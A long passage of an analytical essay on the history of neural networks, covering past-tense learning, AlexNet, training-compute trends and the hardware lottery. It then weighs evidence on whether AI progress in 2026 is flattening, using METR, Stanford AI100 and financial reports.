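The total scores of the network and the rule program on new verbs differed by only two or three verbs, but the network also learned the exceptions, which the rule program did not. When the network got a new irregular verb wrong, it regularised it, as in *throwed*, which is what a person who had never met the verb would probably do. It still made a few odd errors on regular verbs, such as *thun* for *thinned*, but produced no blends like *ated*. The mixture of verbs stayed the same throughout training. Overall performance never dipped, but the network's answers for individual verbs switched between right and wrong. For example, it gave the past tense of *cling* as *clinged* after five passes, *clung*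 after eleven and *clinged* again after fourteen.

These results refute the claim that any network must have the faults of the 1986 network. They do not show which change removed the faults, because Kirov and Cotterell replaced the design, the coding and the learning rule, and used about eight times as many training verbs. In 1995 Gert Westermann and Rainer Goebel also used one recurrent network to read German verbs and another to produce their participles, but these were simple networks like Elman's. The networks could not learn all the training verbs, even with a separate memory for exceptions. Westermann and Goebel suspected that such networks were too hard to train. LSTM addresses that problem, so the new design may have helped, but the comparison is only suggestive because the languages differ.

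A network can get verbs right without behaving like people. Albright and Hayes had asked people for the past tenses of invented verbs such as *scride*, which might become *scrided*, *scrode* or *scrid*. Kirov and Cotterell ranked the possible answers by the network's probabilities and by how many people gave each one. They then compared the two orders using a rank correlation, which is 1 if the orders are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. The network's correlations were 0.48 for regular forms and 0.45 for irregular ones, and the rule program's were 0.35 and 0.36.

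Corkery, Matusevych and Goldwater (2019), in *Are we there yet?*, found that how closely a network's answers matched people's depended on its random starting weights. They trained the same kind of network 20 times from different starting weights. Every copy learned the real verbs almost perfectly, but the correlations with people's answers on invented verbs ranged from 0.15 to 0.56 for regular forms and from 0.23 to 0.41 for irregular ones. They then treated 50 networks as separate participants and combined their answers, which gave correlations of 0.45 for regular forms and 0.19 for irregular ones. The rule program came closest to people in six of eight comparisons, which used different measures and covered both the answers people gave and their ratings. The networks also produced too many irregular forms. Given the invented verb *chind*, people most often left it unchanged, while the networks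 most often produced *chound*.

Stopping training after ten passes brought the networks' answers closer to people's on invented verbs, but the networks got only 6.5 per cent of the real irregular verbs right. *Inflecting when there's no majority* (2020) reported similar limits for German plurals, where the networks did not reproduce the variety in people's answers. *How do we get there?* (2022) tested transformers on the English past tense and again found only a weak match to people's answers for invented verbs.

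Better networks, with more data and computing power, nearly solved the task of inflecting verbs, but they did much less to resolve the dispute about how people do it.

### The ImageNet contest of 2012

In the ImageNet contest, programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories, and an answer counted as correct if the right category was among the program's five best guesses. The lowest error rate was about 28 per cent in 2010 and 26 per cent in 2011. In 2012 Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton reached 15.3 per cent with convolutional networks, while the runner-up had 26.2 per cent. Their design, now known as AlexNet, had much in common with the zip-code network, including shared weights, small patches and training by backpropagation, though almost everything else was different.

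| | Zip-code network, 1989 | AlexNet, 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 7,291 | 1.2 million |
| Numbers in each image | 256 | About 150,000 |
| Adjustable values | 9,760 | 60 million |
| Layers of weights | 4 | 8 |
| Hidden units | S-shaped | Rectified |
| Dropout | No | Yes |
| Training | 3 days on a workstation | 5 or 6 days on two graphics cards |

The contest works as a natural experiment because the competitors had the same training photographs. Most of the network's rivals calculated hand-designed features and then used a simpler classifier such as an SVM. However, the winning entry averaged seven networks, two of which had first trained on a much larger part of ImageNet. Without those two, the error was 16.4 per cent, still about ten percentage points below the runner-up's, so the extra photographs alone do not explain the victory.

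Data also mattered. A network with 60 million weights would have been hard to train on a few thousand photographs, and even with 1.2 million the team found that it overfitted badly without dropout. They also reported that removing any of the middle layers raised the error rate of the network's first guess by about two percentage points. The network needed graphics cards to finish training in days, the photographs to make its size useful, and dropout to get the most from the photographs. Because these factors worked together, the improvement can't be divided into separate shares for each.

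Krizhevsky and his colleagues expected their results to improve with faster graphics cards and larger data sets. Algorithms also improved. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown's finding that by 2019, training a network to AlexNet's standard took 44 times less computing.

### How much computing the old networks used

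Researchers estimate the computing used in training by counting arithmetic operations. Each connection needs a multiplication and an addition in the forward pass, and the backward pass takes about twice as much work, so training takes roughly six operations per connection per example. The zip-code network had 64,660 connections and its training used 167,693 presentations of examples, which gives 6 × 64,660 × 167,693, or about 6.5 × 10¹⁰ operations. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, lists 1.5 × 10¹² for the same network, about 23 times as much, so estimates for old networks can evidently be wrong by a factor of ten or more. Epoch AI's figure may measure what the machine could have done rather than what the training needed, since a workstation doing nearly six million operations a second would reach it in three days.

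Visual Capitalist lists estimates for several well-known systems, using data from Sevilla and his colleagues. The last row of the table is derived from *Training computation of notable AI systems has doubled every 6 months*, in which Giattino and Samborska report that Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra used 100 million times as much training computation as AlexNet.

| System | Year | Operations in training | Multiple of NETtalk |
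|---|---|---|---|
| NETtalk | 1987 | 8.1 × 10¹⁰ | 1 |
| TD-Gammon | 1992 | 1.8 × 10¹³ | 220 |
| AlexNet | 2012 | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ | 5.8 million |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 3.9 trillion |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 2023 | 4.7 × 10²⁵ | 580 trillion |

These differences are much larger than any error in the estimates. Training AlexNet at the rate the 1989 workstation trained the zip-code network would have taken nearly 60,000 years, or about 2,600 years even with Epoch AI's higher figure for the old network.

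Estimates of the growth in computing also depend on the starting point. AlexNet used 5.8 million times as much computing as NETtalk, but only 26,000 times as much as TD-Gammon, which came five years after NETtalk. This may be another reason McClelland's two estimates differ so widely.

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues found in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022) that the computing used for milestone systems doubled about every 21 months before 2010 and about every six months afterwards. At the earlier rate, computing would grow 17,000-fold in 25 years, far less than it grew from NETtalk to AlexNet. Cheap parallel hardware and longer training runs account for part of the difference. The earlier rate is uncertain because the study had only 19 systems from before 2010. The figures also measure the computing that people chose to use, not what they could have bought. Someone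 who believed that larger networks would overfit had no reason to pay for one, so low use of computing was partly a result of pessimism about networks as well as a cause of it.

### The hardware lottery

In 2020 the computer scientist Sara Hooker used "hardware lottery" to describe cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Neural networks are one of her main examples. Ordinary processors follow complicated instructions one after another, which suited symbolic programs better than networks. Graphics cards suited networks, and they were cheap because millions of people wanted to play video games. They were awkward to use for anything else until 2007, when the chip company Nvidia released a general programming language for them. In 2012 researchers at Google trained a network with a billion connections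 on 16,000 processor cores. A year later Adam Coates and his colleagues trained one of that size on three machines with graphics cards.

In *Deep Learning Hardware*, a talk to chip engineers, LeCun (2019) called the history of neural nets "inextricable from hardware" and traced the connection back to the perceptron, which stored its weights in dials turned by motors. The reruns support him, since Cireşan and his colleagues could hardly have trained their best network without a graphics card.

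The idea explains less well why networks lost ground in the 1990s, because SVMs competed with them on the same processors. SVMs could also use graphics cards. In 2008 Bryan Catanzaro and two colleagues used one to train SVMs 9 to 35 times faster than a standard program did on an ordinary processor. The workstations built for symbolic AI and the special chips for neural networks both failed commercially, so hardware that suits a method is evidently not enough unless it is also cheap and keeps improving.

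Hooker's account is also difficult to test, because an idea that failed for lack of suitable hardware leaves no good results as evidence. Her concern was partly about the present, since companies now design chips for the kinds of network that already work. In 2019 Paul Barham and Michael Isard, two Google engineers, described how badly existing chips and software ran capsule networks, an alternative design that Hinton had promoted. Capsule networks may have been a promising idea with the wrong hardware, or they may not have been very good, and nobody can tell which without funding a test on suitable hardware.

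### Ideas that need a large network

A good method can look weak in a small experiment even if the hardware suits it. Suppose a new design is only as efficient as the old one at 10¹¹ operations, about the scale of NETtalk, but its relative efficiency doubles with every tenfold increase in computing. At 10¹⁷ operations, near the scale of AlexNet, the old design would need 64 times as much computing to match it. A careful researcher who tested the new design in 1990 would have found no advantage and abandoned it.

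Gundlach and his colleagues looked for this pattern in language models. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues had estimated that better algorithms produced a 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. When Gundlach's team removed the main improvements from small models, they could account for less than a 100-fold gain, even after adding estimates for methods they had not tested.

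They attributed most of the difference to the change from LSTMs to transformers. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much computing as a transformer to reach a fairly poor standard of prediction, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extrapolating to 2023 training budgets gave a factor of about 350. Nearly all the rest of the scale-dependent gain came from better balancing model size against the amount of text. Most other changes, such as new activation functions, gave about the same modest gain at every scale they tested.

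The large numbers depend on a long extrapolation, because their biggest model had only 29 million weights. They also warn that nobody has tuned LSTMs for large-scale training as thoroughly as transformers, so part of the gap could come from less tuning. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, by contrast, used statistical models and found a negligible role for improvements that change how fast performance grows with scale. But it relied on published results, in which newer methods and larger budgets tend to arrive together, so their effects are hard to separate. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) goes too far in treating the bias towards large scales as conclusively shown. The controlled comparison of LSTMs and transformers is good evidence that some gains depend on scale, though the size of the effect is uncertain.

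Applying this to 1990 requires extrapolation, because even the smallest of these language models used far more computing than NETtalk. In his rerun, Karpathy did test later ideas at the scale of 1989. The miniature transformer did worse than the old design, rectified units alone did little, and he thought that skip connections and similar inventions matter only in much larger networks. Researchers of the time could have come across all of these ideas and reasonably rejected them. But dropout and shifted images appeared to help even the small network, so scale is not the only reason that good ideas went unused.

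### The reruns and the candidate causes

The table sets this evidence against the six possible causes of the rise and the flattening.

| Candidate cause | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rules | Later methods removed about 60 per cent of the zip-code network's errors with the same number of digits | Cireşan and colleagues matched the best digit results with plain backpropagation |
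| Computing power | Plain networks halved their error on MNIST when they became much larger and trained for longer | A laptop 3,000 times faster left the unchanged zip-code network at about the same error |
| Data | Seven times as many digits removed a third of the errors | AlexNet's rivals had the same contest photographs and did much worse |
| Theory | Networks that inflect verbs well still match people's answers poorly | No rerun needed a new theorem, and Kirov and Cotterell removed faults that critics had thought basic to networks |
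| Rival methods | SVMs also became faster on graphics cards, so they were not tied to old hardware | Plain networks and convolutional networks did better once researchers could train large ones |
| Social and funding dynamics | A 12-day run could have made the 1989 network much better, but nobody tried those methods | No rerun changes funding or reputation, so this cause remains untested |

The evidence for computing power as an explanation of why progress flattened is the strongest, but mostly in combination with data and training methods. A computer 3,000 times faster would not have helped the original zip-code network much, and the photographs used to train AlexNet would have been useless to anyone with a 1989 workstation. The evidence for social causes is the weakest. Nobody tried dropout in 1989, perhaps because too few people were working on networks, or perhaps only because nobody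 had thought of it.

Rerunning old models cannot show what ideas researchers would have had with more computing power. Karpathy knew in advance which methods were likely to work, because thousands of people had spent three decades testing them on larger and larger machines. One run with his improved methods would have taken the 1989 workstation almost 12 days, and his laptop could do nearly 3,000 runs in that time. With that many trials, LeCun and his colleagues might have discovered dropout or something better, so some of the improvement attributed to learning rules in the table may be due to computing power. They might also have used the trials on Boltzmann machines, or on some design nobody has considered since.

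The choice of which models to rebuild is also biased. The zip-code network and the past-tense network are famous, and both have successful descendants. Few people rerun their rivals from 1990, such as rule-based programs and hidden Markov models, with millions of times more computing and three decades of advice. Some of those methods would probably improve a great deal too. Until someone tries, the reruns can show that networks had room to improve, but not that they had more room than rival methods.

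## What the episode can and cannot say about future AI progress

In 1989, people judging neural networks could only guess from small demonstrations how far the method would go and how soon. Some published their guesses, and enough time has passed to check them. The results matter to anyone who uses this history to predict AI progress.

### Forecasts from the boom years

MIT Lincoln Laboratory's study for DARPA rated computers by how many network connections they could store and how many they could process per second. Typical machines of 1988 processed roughly 10⁷ connections a second, about a hundredth of the study's figure for a fly. The panels expected machines that could store 10¹⁰ connections and process 10¹² a second within five or six years. They concluded that hardware would not be a major bottleneck over that period if DARPA funded a balanced development programme.

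The forecast implied that speed would grow 100,000-fold, doubling about every four months. Ordinary computers doubled in speed about every 18 months, and at that rate the same growth takes 25 years. It took roughly that long, so for most laboratories the forecast was about twenty years too early. In 2013 Adam Coates's group trained a network with 11 billion connections on 16 machines with graphics cards, and by then a single good card could process about 10¹² connections a second. The largest supercomputers had been fast enough since about 2000, but nobody reserved them for neural networks. The panels had counted on gallium arsenide, analogue and optical chips, none of which replaced ordinary silicon for this work.

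They also warned that without better hardware the field would "once again drift off into the wilderness". That prediction was closer to what happened, although networks lost their standing in machine learning while computers were steadily improving.

The panels had little evidence about practical use. Researchers showed them 77 applications, many of which duplicated one another. Of the 11 that the panels examined closely, only four were in regular use: a program that assessed loan applications, a monitor for a light-bulb production line, a speech recogniser with a vocabulary of 100 words, and a device that stabilised the signal on long-distance telephone lines. The telephone device, which consisted of a single unit, was probably the greatest commercial success.

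Popular Science's *From the archives* reprints a February 1989 article by Naomi Freundlich. She reported that DARPA expected neural networks to approach the complexity of a bee's nervous system in five years. She also listed goals, mostly undated, such as handwriting and face recognition, computer loan officers and self-navigating tanks. She credited the revival to cheap memory, faster computers and better learning rules. The magazine's modern introduction adds that data was the missing ingredient in 1989. The article has aged well, but that may be partly why the magazine chose to reprint it.

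The critics also made predictions, usually about what networks could never do. In *The Blank Slate* (2002), Pinker argued that human thought needs a more sophisticated design than "the uniform tangle of neurons" in generic networks. He thought such networks would have trouble telling a kind from an individual, building a thought out of parts, using words like *all* and *some*, putting one thought inside another, and reasoning with strict categories. Language models now do all of these, though not always reliably. Pinker could reply that a transformer is not a uniform tangle, because it has a mechanism that lets each word draw on the other words that matter to it. But this mechanism contains no grammar or logic, and the model has to learn both from text. Pinker was wrong about how much a general learning method could achieve, and this took about twenty years to become clear.

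| Forecast | Date set for it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Machines with 10¹⁰ connections and a speed of 10¹² a second | 1993 or 1994 | Within reach of ordinary laboratories by about 2013 |
| Networks that read handwriting for businesses | None | Banks installed cheque readers from 1996 |
| Networks that recognise faces | None | About as accurate as people on a standard test in 2014 |
| Self-navigating tanks | None | Still experimental in the 2020s |
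| Generic networks will not handle structured thought | Never | Language models did much of it by the early 2020s |

The optimists were mostly right about what networks would eventually do, but they expected it far too early. The critics were right about the networks they had examined and about most of the following decade, but they underestimated what later networks could do. In 1989, the critics' views were therefore more useful to an investor with a five-year horizon, and the optimists' to someone planning for 2020.

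It is hard to say what evidence should have persuaded a neutral observer in 1990. In *Why Was Deep Learning a Surprise*, the essayist gwern asks which graph he should have believed and cannot remember any that tracked neural networks' performance over time. He thinks events turned out much as a few people, including the roboticist Hans Moravec, predicted in the 1990s. Moravec extrapolated the growth of computing power and paid little attention to what the programs of his day could do.

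### Two arguments from the same history

Some people conclude from the 1990s that the present boom will also fade. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Neural networks boomed in the late 1950s and again in the late 1980s, and progress flattened both times.
2. Both times, researchers solved the easier problems first and wrongly took their early pace as a guide to the harder ones.
3. People are making the same mistake now.
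4. Progress will therefore flatten again.

Chauvet (2018), in *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate*, made a precise version of this argument. He took up the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's remark that AI shows a pattern of "early, dramatic success followed by sudden unexpected difficulties". Chauvet found this pattern in 1958 and 1988, each time with a round of philosophical criticism, and thought a third round was beginning in 2018.

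His regular cycle depends on dating an essay by Dreyfus to 1958. The essay came out in 1965, which makes the gaps 23 and 30 years. The third round of criticism came, but stagnation has not followed in the eight years since, which include GPT-3 and later language models. The second premise holds up better, because any new method may start with a backlog of easier problems, as backpropagation did.

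The opposing argument starts from the causes of the plateau:

1. In the 1990s, researchers lacked the computing power, data and know-how to train large networks.
2. When they got all three, much the same methods improved enormously.
3. The plateau therefore came from shortages and not from a limit of networks as such.
4. Those shortages have ended.
5. Progress will therefore continue.

The reruns of old models support the first two steps, as long as the three shortages are taken together. Gwern offers an explanation for why the shortages lasted so long. Researchers could not find the right techniques without running many failed prototypes on expensive machines, and nobody would pay for the machines without good results. Meanwhile, methods with more built-in knowledge did better on small computers and small data sets. A few enthusiasts could escape this trap only when computing became so cheap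 that they needed almost nobody's permission. He even claims that inventing backpropagation in the 1950s would have made little difference.

That last claim is too strong, because better training methods would have removed many of the zip-code network's errors even on the 1989 workstation. Supporters of any failed method could also use his argument, as they could Hooker's hardware lottery, so it is no help in deciding which unpopular method deserves funding.

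The fourth step has a different weakness. Whether something is in short supply depends on the task, and harder tasks need more of everything. Suppose a network's error falls by a fifth with each tenfold increase in computing. Halving the error would then take about 1,300 times as much computing. That increase would take about five years at the rate of growth since 2010, and 18 years at the slower rate before 2010. So progress can slow sharply while computers are still improving and no network has reached its limit.

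McClelland ended his 2017 talk by remarking that people always seem to think today's limitations are "principled and insurmountable". He thought it rash to predict the future and perhaps more rash to rule anything out. The history of neural networks gives him good reason to say so, but refusing to rule anything out does not help estimate how soon anything will happen.

### What two cases are worth

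The argument from past booms can be turned into a number. Suppose every boom has the same unknown chance *p* of flattening, and that before looking at any cases we consider every value of *p* from 0 to 1 equally likely. If *s* out of *n* booms have flattened, Laplace's rule of succession gives the chance that the next one will flatten as

(*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2)

Both neural network booms so far have flattened, so Laplace's rule of succession gives a probability of 3/4 that the next one will too. That is only a modest increase from the 1/2 the rule gives before any boom has happened. The 90 per cent range for *p*, the underlying chance that a boom flattens, is still wide, at about 0.37 to 0.98.

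The estimate also depends on which outcome we count. Both earlier booms were followed by a revival, so if we count booms that ended for good, the total is zero out of two, and the rule gives a probability of 1/4.

Neither figure includes a date, which is what most people want to know. One way to account for time is to divide the number of flattenings by the years of boom. If the first boom lasted from 1958 to 1966, the second lasted from 1986 to 1996, and the present one began in 2012, there have been two flattenings in 32 years of boom. That gives a chance of flattening of about 6 per cent a year, or roughly 28 per cent over the next five years. Changing any of these dates changes the result.

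All these calculations treat the booms as repeated trials of the same kind. But the first boom came before anyone could train hidden units, while the third uses many of the second's methods and had some of the same leaders, so one could reasonably call it a resumption of the second. With so few cases, it is more useful to ask whether the conditions that caused the earlier plateau are present now. Guest and Martin, who want better theory for neural networks, likewise think the cycle of booms and busts "need not be inevitable".

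### Conditions around 1990 and in late 2026

Every five years, Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence asks a panel of experts to assess the field. *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the panel's findings from November. *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia?* (2026), from the Hungarian business newspaper Világgazdaság, gives financial figures from about the same time. The table compares these with the conditions of the 1980s boom.

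| | Around 1990 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of training computation | Doubled about every 21 months | Has doubled about every six months since about 2010 |
| Data | Thousands of digits or words | Much of the public web, but new high-quality data is running short |
| Money and revenue | A DARPA programme of 33 million dollars and a few small companies | Over 500 billion dollars of AI-related borrowing in a year, and expected revenue of 35 billion at OpenAI alone |
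| Rival methods | Hidden Markov models and decision trees matched or beat networks on several tasks, and SVMs soon did too | Mostly other kinds of neural network |
| Theory | Proofs about what networks can represent, but little on the cost of larger tasks | Measured trends that predict a model's error on text, but not what it will be able to do |
| Breadth of use | Four of the 11 applications that DARPA's panels examined closely | Millions of people use general-purpose systems |

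The availability of rival methods is probably the most important difference in the table. Specialists who gave up on networks in the 1990s could turn to SVMs. Nobody now has an alternative that writes or programs as well as a large neural network, so a period of disappointing results would be less likely to drive researchers away. Widespread use also makes it less likely that work would stop, because companies with paying customers have a reason to keep improving a product even if it no longer surprises anyone.

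Theory has improved less than the other conditions. Researchers can often forecast how well a larger model will predict text, which nobody could do in 1990. They still cannot say in advance which tasks the improvement will make possible, and that was Papert's complaint about exclusive-or.

### Is progress slowing now?

The most widely used measure of recent progress comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on a set of tasks and then gave the tasks to AI models. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model has a 50 per cent chance of completing. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update METR published in November 2026, uses longer and more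 open-ended tasks. Relaying a report by The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra have a horizon of about a working week, and that the horizon has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

This measure shows no plateau, but the models did much worse when success was a matter of judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which models had to design new evaluations for METR. METR's staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

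The comparison with 1986 seems most useful for thinking about this gap. Much of the recent gain in programming and mathematics comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training favours the ones that work. This method suits tasks where a program can check the answer. Those tasks may be today's backlog, and progress on them may be a poor guide to progress on work such as choosing a research direction, where the result may take years to judge. But the gains may also carry over better than expected, as backpropagation did once it had enough data. The evidence from 1986 is not enough to settle whether they will.

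Other evidence suggests that AI is speeding up its own development. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the company's scores on a combined index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused this. It tentatively credited about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to the use of AI in research.

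The estimate is fragile. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists METR's own further doubts, including that the index favours tasks that are easy to check and that growth in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. METR saw no major obstacle to progress over the next 12 months but had little confidence in that conclusion. Anthropic, which was then preparing to go public, also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders have to take much of the finding on trust.

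Records of everyday work give more reason for scepticism. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used figures that OpenAI and Google had published about their own researchers' use of AI to estimate the length of task that the models completed 80 per cent of the time. His estimates were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Estimates based on benchmarks were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Some of this gap comes from how task length is defined, because METR uses the time taken by generally skilled people, and an expert in the subject may be several times faster. Real tasks are also less clearly specified than test questions.

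A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If real work followed the benchmarks at the same pace, it would be only about 18 months behind. Naam thinks real work is falling further behind, since OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts he examined. Four months is a short period for judging a trend, and he had to adjust the company's data for vague instructions and faulty tools. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that higher spending and other inputs explain much of the recent acceleration. That conflicts with METR's emphasis on AI assistance, but not necessarily with its narrower finding about training computation, since a company can also spend more on staff and experiments.

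### Who expects what

The people who expect progress to slow have different reasons. The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that laboratories could at first expand reinforcement learning with little extra computing because they were doing so little of it. If it takes up 1 per cent of the computing in a training run, increasing it tenfold adds only 9 per cent to the total. If it takes up half, the same increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. This is a specific reason to expect a slowdown, but it assumes that nobody finds a more efficient way to do the training.

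LeCun thinks that models trained mainly on text will not reach human-level intelligence, because they learn too little about how the physical world works and cannot plan well in it. He has started a company to develop an alternative, so he has a stake in this view. He expects the alternative to be a neural network too, so his prediction is about one kind of neural network, as Minsky and Papert's theorems were.

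Marcus doubts networks more generally. He argues, as he did in the 1990s, that they are unreliable on cases unlike their training examples and need to be combined with symbolic methods. Benchmark scores have risen a great deal since he published his essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" in March 2022, so the title was wrong about performance. His complaint about reliability has held up better, and Naam's figures give it some support.

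According to Constantin, the Stanford panel said that the strategy of adding more computing and data is reaching its limits. The panel expects smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time for reasoning to drive the next phase. It is predicting a change in method, which could happen without slowing progress in what the systems can do.

At the other extreme, the blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR's report on Anthropic as a sign that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors without human help, may be less than a year away. He calls this a naive extrapolation and allows that unseen obstacles could prevent it. He also points out that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, which suggests that experts can still underestimate progress as well as overestimate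 it.

Thezvi considers progress several months ahead of AI 2027, a scenario in which AI takes over its own development. Naam thinks the same scenario overestimates, by a factor of more than a hundred, the length of real tasks that AI can do. They differ because thezvi is looking at the speed of research and Naam at unaided work on ordinary tasks. The *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026, which Bengio chaired, treated a slowdown, steady progress and a dramatic acceleration as all possible by 2030.

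### Shortages that could return

A shortage of data has the clearest precedent. The largest models have already trained on much of the good text online. A model can produce its own training data, as TD-Gammon did by playing against itself, but the rules of backgammon determine who won. For tasks without such a test, people still have to judge the results, and expert judgement is slow and expensive.

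Electric power did not matter for networks that ran on a single workstation. According to the Stanford panel, data centres are now straining supplies of energy and fresh water. Local opposition has also grown, and Constantin reports that American voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November 2026. Companies can build elsewhere, but a delay of a year or two matters if computing is expected to double every six months.

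In the 1990s, special chips for neural networks lost to ordinary processors. Special chips have now won, and the problem is supply, which depends heavily on Nvidia's designs and on one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC. Amazon and Alphabet are developing their own chips partly to reduce their dependence on Nvidia, but they still need another company to manufacture them.

Money may run short sooner than any of these. Világgazdaság, citing The Information, reports that OpenAI may spend 45 billion dollars more than it takes in this year, a shortfall about 80 per cent larger than earlier forecasts. With revenue of 35 billion, it would spend about 2.30 dollars for every dollar earned. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent 8.9 billion dollars on computing, only 27 per cent of which went on serving paying customers. Most of the rest paid for research, training and free use, which a company could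 cut if investors lost patience.

Lenders have already become more selective. In three months, the extra interest that investors demand for the risk of lending rose by 5.57 percentage points for CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI computing, and by 1.78 points for Oracle. The Stanford panel concluded that AI "is not yet paying its way". A financial crisis in AI would probably slow the growth of training computation, but it would not make existing models worse, and companies could keep selling them, which would give them much more to rely on than researchers had in the 1990s.

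AI companies could also choose to slow progress. Anthropic has postponed training its next models by at least six weeks, until January, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for the whole industry to slow down. *OpenAI chief scientist thinks 'perplexity' might be the key* (Kahn, 2026) reports Jakub Pachocki's proposal to coordinate such a slowdown using perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next word. A model that always gives the correct word a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, and better models have lower values. OpenAI has since published the perplexity of its base models over time, as thezvi notes in *AI #197*.

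If companies agreed to limit how fast this number falls, AI progress might flatten much as it did in the 1990s. Because the companies would have chosen the slowdown, it would not be a third case of a neural-network boom running out of ideas or computing power.
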